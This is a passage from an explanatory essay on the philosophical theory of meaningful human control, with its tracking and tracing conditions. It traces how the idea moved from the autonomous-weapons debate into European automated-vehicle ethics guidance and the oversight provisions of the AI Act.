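# Meaningful human control in European automated-vehicle ethics guidance and AI oversight law

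## The two conditions and how to test a legal text against them

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should stay in command of an autonomous system and answerable for what it does. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013 for weapons that choose their own targets. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions that they named tracking and tracing. They suggested that the theory fits self-driving cars as well as drones.

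Europe now has civil rules and guidance on human control. In 2020, a group of experts advised the European Commission on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. To judge from their wording how much of tracking and tracing these texts contain, we need to state the two conditions precisely enough to compare them with a single clause.

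### Why a person "in the loop" was not enough

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (2013), in response to unclear British policy. A defence minister had promised Parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. Yet the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. These positions were compatible because someone always sets some parameters of a mission, which counts as human control on a loose reading. Article 36 added "meaningful" to exclude that reading. It wanted three things for every individual attack: adequate information for the operator and planners about the target, the setting and the likely effects; a positive human action to start the attack; and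 people who answer for the outcome.

A positive human action for each shot is neither sufficient nor always necessary for meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea what the target is or why it is being fired at. By contrast, at least 30 countries own defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles too fast for anyone to approve each shot. People set the rules of engagement, switch the system on, watch it and can switch it off, and Horowitz and Scharre count that as meaningful control.

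It was much less clear what should replace the button test. Horowitz and Scharre proposed that people make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, that they have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that weapons be tested and their operators trained. They also warned that "meaningful human control", left undefined, could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Nor was it clear what people should control. The UN's disarmament research institute observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014) that people had started to drop Article 36's reference to individual attacks, so the control might be over whole weapon systems, their critical functions or single attacks.

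Diplomats have still not settled the matter. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons provisionally agreed on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its *Rolling text* (2025). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, kept a November 2026 conference in Geneva from opening treaty negotiations. The experts now have until 2028 to draft an instrument whose legal form remains open. The International Committee of the Red Cross has kept the older phrase. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats realistic testing and adequate predictability as essential to making control meaningful, which means that part of control takes place well before anyone uses the weapon.

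Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a fuller diagnosis of what goes wrong with a person in the loop. The person may be able to influence one part of a process while the parts that matter more morally lie out of reach, or may lack the information and options to do anything useful. They may make a real causal difference and still be unable to react well under the circumstances, or have a mistaken idea of what the machine can do. And criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity before it blames anyone, so a state that simply appoints a person to take the blame will often do so unfairly and then fail in court. The result is a culpability gap: a system wrongs or harms someone and no person can fairly be blamed. (Most of the literature uses a wider term, "responsibility gap", which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation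 in which no moral agent is responsible.)

### Tracking

The theory comes from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that mechanism, and they adapt responsiveness to reasons into a condition called tracking and ownership into one called tracing.

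A system meets the tracking condition when its behaviour demonstrably and verifiably responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, no matter how many layers of software or hardware separate the human from the effect. The test is counterfactual, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take its form from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a soldier uses a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks the facts if it would report children when they were there and would not report them when they weren't. It must also track reasons, so its behaviour would have to change accordingly if the facts or the soldier's moral reasons changed in a way that called for a different plan.

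Good results do not establish that a system is tracking the right properties. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error by looking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, but its past successes could not have revealed this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do allow for statistical systems, which can't be expected to be right every time, but someone then has to set a reasonable threshold for how responsive the system must be.

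The definition requires that the reasons be human but does not specify whose they must be. A system may ignore its operator in some circumstances and remain under meaningful human control, provided that it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others along the chain, such as designers, programmers or legislators. For automated driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the car must always follow the traffic rules set by public authorities on society's behalf, and sometimes unwritten conventions that reflect road users' interests, but possibly not one driver's eccentric reading of either. They offer this as an illustration, and choosing the relevant people requires a separate moral judgement. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), which van den Hoven co-wrote, still lists "how do we define the relevant human" among the open questions.

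Two further points affect how one reads a law. First, a system can satisfy the tracking condition without being good. On the 2018 account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies the condition because the weapon does what the commander wants. The commander is culpable, which is what control is supposed to ensure. Second, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, and distal reasons, which are more general and more remote in time. A system can follow every proximal instruction and still fail to serve the distal reasons behind them.

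### Tracing

The tracing condition builds on the example of a drunk driver. The driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, but we still blame them because we trace their responsibility back to an earlier choice to drink while knowing that they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person at two times to several people and a machine. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have in the world, and that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward that person because of those effects.

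Tracing requires at least one person to understand both the system's limits and their own moral responsibility for its use. In one of the paper's cases, programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that the military will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs, but insufficient training has led them to overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails because the required knowledge is spread over the two groups and no single person has all of it.

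The person in control may be far from the action. Some writers on weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that a human decide on each attack shortly before it happens. M. Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's existing targeting procedures keep control even when nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be exercised from a distance, but not that following the procedures is enough. A procedure can require a general to assess a weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the enemy's chances of hacking it and the staff's ability to switch it off at once, but the general may not be able to make those assessments. A legal duty is also not enough if commanders lack the training and experience to feel that the system's actions are theirs. This last point fits a little awkwardly with the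 definition, which accepts a person who is merely "in the position to understand".

Short restatements of the tracing condition tend to leave out most of its content. In research on partially automated driving, for instance, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) gives the condition as the possibility of tracing responsibility for a system's behaviour to at least one human. The 2018 paper's abstract gives nearly as little detail. A legislator could satisfy this short version by naming someone to pay damages. The full version, which also requires understanding and awareness, is the one to test a legal text against.

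### Six questions and three grades

The two conditions can be split into six questions to ask about any provision, each covering one part of a condition. Each part is then graded as kept, narrowed or left out. It is kept if complying with the provision guarantees that the part is met, and left out if compliance makes no difference to whether it is met. Anything in between is narrowed, because the provision covers fewer people or situations, substitutes something weaker, or carries a qualifier such as "where possible".

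| Question | Kept | Narrowed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking: whose reasons count? | Those of all the people relevant in the situation | Those of one party only, such as the operator | Nobody's |
| Tracking: must behaviour vary with those reasons? | Yes, and with the relevant facts | No, but someone can stop or override the system | No, and nobody need be able to stop it |
| Tracing: does the text identify at least one person? | Yes, a human being, by name or role | Only a company or an office | No |
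| Tracing: must they understand the system? | Yes, or have the means to understand its capabilities and effects | Only in part | No |
| Tracing: must they recognise that others may hold them responsible? | Yes, or have the means to recognise it | They are answerable, but nobody need make them aware of it | No |
| Tracing: where in the chain may they stand? | Anywhere from design to use | At one end only | Nowhere, since the text identifies no one |

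The row on stopping is marked "narrowed" because a stop button is a real but partial substitute, although many people would call it the essence of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system whose behaviour must vary with reasons, so an alert person with a stop button adds some tracking. If a child ran into the road, for example, the person would stop the car. But this works only for reasons that the person notices in time, and only where stopping is the right response.

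The question about the chain differs from the rest because the 2018 account does not require the human to be at any particular place in it. A provision that covers only the user is therefore narrower in scope without being weaker in what it requires of that user. Using grades at all is also open to doubt. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, finds it unclear whether control in the 2018 sense is all-or-nothing. The talk of thresholds suggests that tracking comes in degrees, while "at least one human" suggests a yes-or-no condition. The three grades can be used either way, because they measure a provision's wording, not the amount of control over any actual machine.

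The test also does not measure uptake, meaning demonstrable influence of the philosophical account on a policy text. A drafter who has never heard of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven may arrive at a similar sentence from product-safety law or aviation, so uptake needs separate evidence. Calling a condition "left out" is not a criticism of the text, because whether law ought to copy the conditions is open to dispute.

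Here is an invented provision to try the questions on:

> The company that runs a delivery robot shall ensure that a trained person monitors the robot in use and is able to stop it.

The legal text narrows the tracking condition in two ways. First, the only reasons that can affect the robot are those of the person who monitors it, so pedestrians count only if that person happens to care about them. Second, the robot's behaviour need not vary with any reasons at all. A robot that blocks the wheelchair ramp whenever the pavement is crowded complies, as long as someone can halt it.

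The provision keeps the tracing condition's requirement to identify a human being. It narrows the requirement of understanding, because "trained" may mean no more than an hour's practice with the stop button. It leaves out recognition of responsibility. Because the duty falls on the company, the person at the screen may reasonably assume that the company is responsible for everything. The provision also limits the human's place in the chain to use and doesn't mention the people who designed the robot.

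If the drafter also requires the trained person to understand the robot's capabilities and likely effects, and to know that they may have to answer for harm it does, understanding and recognition both move up to "kept". Tracking does not change. To improve it, the drafter would have to write a requirement for the robot itself, for example that it must leave ramps clear for people who need them. The same can happen in real texts, where a legislator can write a great deal about the person in charge without placing any demand on how the machine behaves.

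### Where a reader may find such a sentence

The grades concern content. Whether anyone has to obey is a separate matter, and it depends on the kind of document.

The robot sentence would not be legally binding if it appeared in an expert recommendation. The European Commission regularly asks outside specialists for advice and publishes their recommendations, which officials may use or ignore when they later draft law. The 2020 report on automated vehicles is one such recommendation.

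An EU regulation is a law that applies directly in every member state, without any national act to put it into force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, normally adopt it together. The AI Act is a regulation. Its numbered articles contain the duties. The recitals, which are the paragraphs before Article 1, give reasons for those duties and help courts interpret them, but create none of their own. If the robot sentence appeared in a recital, it would only be a hint about what some article means.

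Regulations often leave technical detail to the Commission, which adopts an implementing act under the supervision of a committee of national representatives. The act is also binding, within the limits of the parent regulation. Its usual title, "Commission Implementing Regulation", is easy to confuse with the parent regulation's title. Vehicle law relies heavily on implementing acts for type-approval, the official certification that a vehicle type meets the safety rules. A manufacturer needs this certification before selling vehicles of that type.

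A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow it. But once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, while others have to demonstrate compliance by other means. Most will prefer to rely on the presumption. If a regulation contained the robot sentence and a harmonised standard described a one-hour course on the stop button as adequate training, "trained" would probably come to mean having taken that course.

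## How the idea moved from weapons debates into European civil policy

Drafters of European rules on human control could have taken their wording from the weapons campaign, from the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, or from engineers and lawyers, who had been writing about human supervision of machines for decades before the other two. Rules based on any of these sources often sound alike, so similar wording is weak evidence that the drafters had read Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.

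### Four tests for uptake

Shared authorship is the easiest test to apply. If one of the two philosophers helped write a document, he had the opportunity to include the theory, but he may not have done so, or his colleagues on the committee may have removed it. Citations are better evidence, depending on what they cite and why. A footnote to Article 36 shows a debt to the weapons campaign, but a footnote to the 2018 paper in a passage about privacy would not show where the document's idea of control came from.

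Wording is evidence of influence only if it is distinctive, since anybody might write "human oversight" or "human control". "Meaningful human control" is rarer and points to the weapons debate, but a drafter could take the phrase from that debate without encountering the two conditions. Only "tracking" and "tracing", or a description of a system that responds to human reasons, would point to Delft. For legislation, the best evidence is the drafting record: earlier versions, amendments and their sponsors' stated reasons.

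Influence counts as documented here if a citation or drafting record links a passage on control to the theory, or if one of the theorists wrote the passage. It is plausible if there was a channel, such as a shared member or an acknowledged source text, but no evidence links that channel to the passage. Anything less is resemblance. A missing citation is stronger evidence against influence in an expert report with a bibliography than in an EU regulation, because regulations rarely cite scholars.

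### A white paper for the Dutch road authority

Two years before the 2018 paper appeared, Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the national roads and waterways, commissioned a white paper on the ethics of automated driving from Delft University of Technology. In that paper, *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, Santoni de Sio (2016) started from the weapons debate. Cars, unlike weapons, are not designed to kill, but he argued that two worries about weapons still apply. It may be wrong to give a machine full control over a potentially lethal activity, and there may be nobody to hold responsible when the machine behaves recklessly. He cited Horowitz and Scharre, the UN's disarmament research institute, and a manuscript he and van den Hoven had under review.

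The white paper already contains a version of the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio defined a person as controlling an autonomous system's behavior if the system belongs to a larger whole and that person's moral and practical reasons guide how the whole works. For driving, the whole includes the vehicle, the road infrastructure and the legal institutions. He compared this with what the philosopher Andy Clark calls "ecological control", in which someone directs an activity from the top and leaves the details to other parts, much as people leave most of their movements to unconscious mechanisms. The tracing side was less developed. He wanted some human to be morally and legally liable for every wrong a vehicle commits, on grounds a criminal court would accept. His definition of control did not yet require a single person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it.

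He then applied the idea to three designs. For partial automation, he preferred a clear division of tasks, in which the car drives itself on well-mapped, well-marked motorways and the human drives everywhere else. The vehicle then always follows somebody's reasons, either the driver's or those of the car's designers and the road planners. He thought it much riskier to let the car steer and brake while the driver stands by to intervene. Drivers may overestimate the system and fail to step in, or underestimate it and take over when they shouldn't. Even a willing driver may not have time to work out what is happening.

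The second design was supervised automation, in which trained staff in a control room watch over slow driverless pods. Santoni de Sio liked that these supervisors would not face the time pressure or emotional strain of someone on board. He thought full automation might stay under meaningful human control in principle, but that this would be very difficult to achieve with the technology and law of the time. He recommended starting with the first two designs and keeping all automated driving within meaningful human control, to prevent new kinds of accident and avoid responsibility gaps.

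One of the theory's authors wrote this document, so the theory's influence on it is obvious. Connekt, a Dutch mobility network that had hosted the expert seminars on ethical choices around self-driving vehicles, also drew on the theory. Its white paper *‘Meaningful human control’ should ground moral choices re automated driving* (2016) opens by summing up the seminars' advice that people should always maintain control over the system's behaviour. The white paper has a section explaining that "meaningful" does not mean direct, so the advice does not require a driver with both hands on the wheel.

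### Similar rules from Germany

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) gave some very similar advice. The federal transport minister had appointed it in 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, and it published twenty rules. Rule 16 requires an interface that always shows whether the human or the technology is responsible for control, and it calls for a stored record of handovers. Rule 17 calls for software that makes an abrupt handover to the driver almost unnecessary. Under rule 19, a vehicle in an emergency must reach a safe condition without human help.

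These rules do fairly well on the six questions. Rule 16 preserves recognition of responsibility, at least for drivers, because drivers who can always see that they are in control can recognise that they will answer for it. Rule 20 narrows understanding because it calls for driving lessons to teach and test the proper handling of automated systems, which may fall short of understanding what those systems can do and what effects they may have. Rule 10 shifts accountability from the motorist towards manufacturers, operators and the bodies that take infrastructure, policy and legal decisions. It also narrows identification, because nobody inside those organisations needs to know about this accountability.

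The rules also cover how the vehicle itself behaves. It should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and in an unavoidable accident it must allow damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Its behaviour therefore has to vary with the interests of people outside the car. This is narrower than the tracking condition because safety is the only interest these rules cover, but the delivery-robot provision had no such requirement.

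Nothing in the Commission's report connects these rules to Delft. The phrase "meaningful human control" does not occur in it, and the bibliography lists neither philosopher. The outside experts the Commission heard came from German ministries, agencies, universities and industry. The bibliography does include one entry each by Jean-François Bonnefon and Miloš Mladenović, who later joined the EU's 2020 expert group, but these works concern moral dilemmas and fairness in traffic control. On automation itself, the Commission cited Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 classic of human-factors research, for the point that people lose skills they no longer practise.

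The German reasoning also differs from the Delft account. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving started from individual freedom, in which it included the freedom to make objectively unreasonable decisions, such as driving more aggressively. It wrote that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom. In the Delft account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggested that a car should possibly ignore one driver's eccentric reading of the traffic rules. The German rules therefore only resemble the Delft account, and they resemble it least on whose reasons count.

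### The phrase reaches the Commission's advisers

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises the European Commission, adopted its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* in March 2018. Van den Hoven was then one of the group's fifteen members and its rapporteur, the member who usually does most of the drafting. The statement reports what seems to be a "broad consensus", in debates about both weapons and autonomous vehicles, that meaningful human control is essential for moral responsibility. The group explained the principle to mean that people rather than software should keep the final say, which makes people morally responsible for the outcome.

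"Broad consensus" overstated the agreement on vehicles. The German commission had finished its work nine months earlier without using the phrase "meaningful human control". The group's statement cites Article 36 in a footnote, not the philosophical paper, and does not set out the tracking or tracing conditions. The group still listed the meaning of "meaningful human control" over weapons as a question that needed attention, although its rapporteur published an answer that same year.

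Parts of the tracking and tracing conditions appear elsewhere in the statement. Under the heading of autonomy, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies asked for control over autonomous systems and knowledge about them. It wanted the systems to be transparent and predictable so that users could intervene or shut them down when they thought this morally required. This covers some of the understanding that tracing requires. It also gives the user's moral reasons some effect on the machine, but only when the user intervenes or shuts it down. The principle of responsibility, under which systems should be designed so that their effects align with a plurality of human values and rights, comes closer to tracking. However, it does not describe any circumstance in which a system would have to behave differently.

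The group also asked whether humans would become "moral 'crumple zones'", put there just to absorb liability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about the same unfair scapegoating, but the group did not turn its question into a requirement.

The evidence shows that a Delft author helped carry the phrase from weapons to vehicles, and that the cited source was the weapons campaign. Any influence of the two conditions is plausible but not documented. The statement gives the group's collective opinion and does not show who proposed which sentence or whether van den Hoven ever suggested a fuller definition.

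### From "meaningful control" to people in and on the loop

In 2018 the Commission also set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which included neither philosopher. The group published a draft of its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that December, consulted stakeholders and delivered a revised text the following March. The earlier statement had a route into the Guidelines, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) records that they build in particular on the work of the European Group on Ethics and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency.

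Yet the Guidelines' passage on control uses different language. The first of their seven requirements is "human agency and oversight". The summary page *AI Ethics Guidelines*, on an Austrian government site, lists three ways to achieve it: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which the expert group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitors it at work. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decides when and how to use it. *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a brief by Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019) for the German think tank cep, mentions the choice not to use AI at all, room for human discretion and the power to override a decision.

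All three options describe what a person can do to a system, but not what the system's behaviour must respond to, so they narrow tracking to intervention. The human in command is closest to the 2018 account, because this person may be far from the action and has to think about more than the next output. But none of the options requires anyone to recognise their own responsibility. A person can also hold any of the three positions without the knowledge or time to use it well, which was the original complaint about the person "in the loop".

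"Meaningful human control" plausibly influenced the Guidelines' general principle that humans should stay in charge, but the loop terms in the three options suggest that those options had another origin. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, had already distinguished human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop weapons. The weapons debate may therefore have influenced the options without the concept of "meaningful human control", although engineers had also long used the same terms.

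### Parliament keeps the phrase

The European Parliament kept closer to the campaign's original wording. In September 2018 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons that called for an EU position ensuring meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems.

Parliament's January 2021 resolution on AI and international law went further, applying the principle to civil as well as military AI. Parliament explained that a person should at all times have the means to correct, halt or disable the system if it behaves unexpectedly or someone interferes with it. This narrows tracking to a power to intervene and omits the adequate information and accountable people that Article 36 had wanted for weapons. Given the resolution's subject, Parliament probably drew on the weapons debate, but its explanation shows no sign of the Delft theory.

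Resolutions of this kind express Parliament's opinion and are not binding. When Parliament drafted a model regulation on the ethics of AI in October 2020, it asked for "full human oversight" of high-risk technologies and a way to regain full human control when needed. Parliament may have avoided "meaningful human control" because the phrase seemed too vague for a legal duty, although "full" is hardly more precise.

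### How the Commission arrived at Article 14

The Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI gave four examples of human oversight. A person might approve an output before it takes effect, or review it afterwards. A person might also monitor the system and intervene in real time, for instance by pressing a stop button in a driverless car. Or the designers might build in limits, for instance by making a driverless car stop operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

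That last example is closer to tracking than any of the three 2019 options. The car has to behave differently when a relevant fact changes, even if no human notices the fog. Designers and regulators hold the reason for that difference on behalf of everyone on the road. But the white paper presents this as only one of several possible forms of oversight, so a system could meet its idea of oversight with a button alone.

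The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In the accompanying memorandum, it derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the 2019 Guidelines, which makes them the only documented precursor of Article 14. The proposed Article 14(1) required these systems to be designed so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools".

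Under the accompanying recital 48, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system has operational constraints that it cannot override and that it "is responsive to the human operator". This last phrase most invites comparison with Delft, because responsiveness is the central idea of the tracking condition. But the 2018 account requires responsiveness to reasons, which may belong to people other than the operator. A car that obeys an order to drive through a red light is responsive to its operator, but on the 2018 account it fails to respond to the public authorities that put the light there. "Responsive" is also an ordinary word for a machine that follows its control inputs. The phrase therefore only resembles the Delft idea, and the recital creates no duty of its own.

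The operational constraints in the same sentence more likely came from the Commission's own white paper, where it had written about built-in limits a year earlier.

### The transport committee objects

Several parliamentary committees gave opinions on the proposal. The Maltese member Josianne Cutajar prepared the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Transport and Tourism* (2022), which presents "an understanding of Human Oversight in the context of transport". Three of its amendments dealt with human oversight.

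One amendment added an exception to the first paragraph of Article 14, so that designers would have to make effective oversight possible "unless human supervision compromises the safety" of the system. Cutajar argued that the degree of oversight should fit the specific risks, the level of automation, the context and the intended use, and that human oversight is not always the safest option in transport. Another amendment required overseers to understand when a system's decision is preferable to human oversight. The third added to recital 48 that, when an accident is imminent, EU and international standards should determine in which cases a human's ability to take back control prevails over the system's decision.

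On the 2018 account, which does not equate control with a stop button, these amendments need not be a retreat from human control. The relevant reasons may belong to people other than the passenger, who may thwart them by grabbing the wheel in the last second before a crash. The amendment on overseers also addresses a danger that Santoni de Sio had described for Rijkswaterstaat, in which drivers take over when they should leave the car alone. However, the amendments would have removed a human safeguard without requiring responsiveness to human reasons in its place. A safety exception ensures only that the machine is safer without the human, and the machine might still fail to respond to people's other reasons.

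The justifications in the European Parliament draft are based on safety, sector-specific law and the competitiveness of European transport. They cite neither philosopher, nor the Commission's 2020 report on vehicle ethics. The similarity to the Delft account is therefore a coincidence, probably because anyone who thinks about fast vehicles soon sees the limits of human intervention. The amendment would also have had limited effect on cars, because the Commission's proposal already exempted vehicles covered by EU type-approval law from most of its articles, including Article 14. That left the amendment to apply to other systems, such as those that manage road traffic.

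The final Article 14 contains neither the exception nor the duty to know when the machine decides better. It requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Cutajar had named almost the same factors, but proportionality is a standard idea in EU law, so the transport committee was not necessarily the source.

Another change during the negotiations is more directly relevant to tracing. The Commission had proposed that overseers be able to "fully understand" a high-risk system's capacities and limitations. The legislators changed this to "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations, possibly as a concession to how opaque the systems are. The 2018 account does not obviously require full understanding either.

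### Older sources for the same words

Three older traditions explain much of Article 14 without reference to philosophy. The first is supervisory control, which the American engineer Thomas Sheridan and others developed from the 1960s onwards for remote manipulators, aircraft and industrial plants. A human supervisor sets the goals, an automatic system carries out the task, and the supervisor monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. Article 14 divides the work in nearly the same way. Supervisory control also explains why the article covers interfaces and warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which human-factors researchers had studied in pilots.

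The second source is machinery safety. EU law has long required most machines to have an emergency stop, and the AI Act borrows much of its structure from the same family of product-safety laws. The proposed Article 14 required a "stop" button or a similar procedure, with the quotation marks in the original. An emergency stop on a press or conveyor belt protects people only if the machine is safe once stopped. That is often the case in a factory, but a vehicle stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is often in danger.

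The third possible source, data-protection law, gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions. European regulators had advised that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Recital 48 says that overseers should have the necessary "competence, training and authority", and the similar wording makes borrowing plausible.

No drafting record shows which of these traditions the drafters used, and they could easily have used all three. But each explains particular words in the text (the interface, the button, the authority to intervene). The Delft theory would instead suggest wording about the reasons a system must respond to and about people who know that others may hold them responsible, and the Commission used neither. Documents do link van den Hoven's ethics group to the Guidelines and the Guidelines to the proposal, and the Commission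 acknowledged both links. This makes some indirect influence on the general principle plausible, but the only evidence of influence on the wording of Article 14 is resemblance.

Vehicle ethics offers a much more direct connection. Santoni de Sio was rapporteur of the expert group behind *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), which made twenty recommendations. In *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, Santoni de Sio (2021) counts his own 2016 white paper, the European Group on Ethics statement and the 2019 Guidelines among the report's major references. He mentions them for their shared approach to innovation, which brings in ethical questions and stakeholders early, and not for their views on control. He does connect several of the recommendations to meaningful human control, but he warns that the article reflects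 his own view and not necessarily that of the whole group. The report's text and endnotes would have to show whether his thirteen colleagues endorsed the theory or only recommendations that happen to fit it.

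## The 2020 expert report on connected and automated vehicles

The report by Bonnefon and colleagues for the European Commission closely restates the tracing condition, citing the 2018 paper. The tracking condition is less evident in the report, and the phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the main text.

### Fourteen advisers

Member states set up a task force on the ethics of automated driving after ministers met the Commission and industry in Frankfurt in September 2017. The task force recommended a discussion at European level, and in May 2018 the Commission announced an expert group. According to Parlementaire Monitor's *Horizon 2020 Commission Expert Group to advise on specific ethical issues* (2019), a copy of the Commission's register entry, the group was informal and temporary. Its members came from a database of experts who had answered an open call. Part of its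 mission was to help address ethical concerns that the Commission considered essential for "securing public acceptance and trust".

The group's chairman was Jean-François Bonnefon, a social psychologist known for studying whom people think a self-driving car should hit when a crash is unavoidable. By Santoni de Sio's count, the other members were four philosophers (including himself), four transport engineers, two lawyers, a data scientist, a traffic psychologist and a social scientist. Mladenović, one of the engineers, described the work as a process of translation between disciplines in *EU Commission Expert Group to advise on specific ethical issues* (2021).

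The group held six formal meetings between June 2019 and June 2020. One was a workshop where researchers, policymakers, associations and companies could propose changes to a draft. The Commission published the report on 18 September 2020.

The twenty recommendations are not binding. The experts worked independently, and the report includes a notice that its views are not necessarily the Commission's. They wrote that some of the recommendations might serve as a basis for new regulations, and they listed "suggested first steps" for policymakers, researchers, and manufacturers and deployers. By "deployers" they meant companies that run automated vehicles for freight or passenger services, which is narrower than the AI Act's use of the word. Their definition of an automated vehicle covers all five levels of driving automation in the engineering standard J3016, so it includes cars in which a human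 driver has to keep watching the road.

### Five kinds of responsibility

The final chapter starts from the claim that automation redistributes human responsibility instead of reducing it. Bonnefon and colleagues distinguish five kinds of responsibility, each of which can be lost in a different way.

| Kind | What it means | What opens a gap | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Having a duty to prevent harm or bring about benefits | The technology is new and nobody has specified who must do what | 16 |
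| Virtue | Being able and motivated to carry out one's duties | Organisations do not build or reward a culture of responsibility | 17 |
| Accountability | Having to explain what happened and one's part in it | No forum exists where anyone must give an explanation | 18 |
| Culpability | Being open to blame or punishment | It is unclear who was responsible for an error or accident | 19 |
| Liability | Facing legal consequences, chiefly having to pay compensation | The law is incomplete, has loopholes or is badly used | 20 |

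Obligation and virtue concern what people should do before a vehicle is on the road, and the other three concern what happens after something goes wrong. The experts noted that earlier policy documents had mostly dealt with accountability and liability.

Keeping the five kinds of responsibility separate prevents liability from substituting for the others. An insurer can close a liability gap by paying the victim even if nobody understands the vehicle or feels responsible for it. The group therefore warned that neither insurance nor a manufacturer's promise to pay should allow anyone to stop preventing accidents, explaining them or accepting blame for avoidable mistakes. By the same reasoning, the tracing condition requires more than a duty to pay damages.

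Recommendations 16 and 17 help make tracing possible. Recommendation 16 asks policymakers to work with engineers, companies, researchers and the public to list who has which duties, and to whom. But people who know their duties may still lack the skill or the will to carry them out, or may fear losing their jobs if they raise an ethical concern. Recommendation 17 therefore calls for a culture of responsibility modelled on aviation's safety culture, including changes to driver training and licensing and rewards for individuals who take responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had likewise argued that military commanders need training as well as legal duties.

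### Explaining a car through human choices

Recommendation 18, on the duty to explain, requires that the relevant people or organisations can understand each action of a vehicle and explain it in terms of what at least one human being chose or did while designing, controlling or using the system. It does not require each action to be causally traceable to something an individual did.

Suppose a car brakes hard for a plastic bag. No particular human act made it brake, and the causes include a huge number of sensor readings and training examples. But an engineer may be able to satisfy Recommendation 18 by explaining that her team chose to treat every unidentified object as an obstacle, because failing to stop for a child is much worse than stopping for litter.

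Endnote 60 to this passage cites Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2019), a paper on the tracking condition that helps to explain why the group could drop the causal requirement. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe the idea that we refer to intentions to make sense of behaviour and leave its physical causes to other kinds of explanation. They add Donald Davidson's observation that one action has many correct explanations, some narrow and some broad. For example, a car steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, but also because she wants to get home and be rested for work tomorrow. They extend this to systems involving many people, where a designer's plan or a society's traffic norm may explain what the car does just as well as the driver's intention.

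Being able to explain a car's behaviour after the event does not amount to tracking. If the engineer's team had left out the sensor that detects cyclists at night to save money, it could explain every resulting collision by citing that choice. But the car would still not respond to the reasons of the cyclists or of the authorities who make the traffic rules. Recommendation 18 ensures that human choices can account for the car's behaviour, but not that the behaviour would have been different if the relevant reasons had been.

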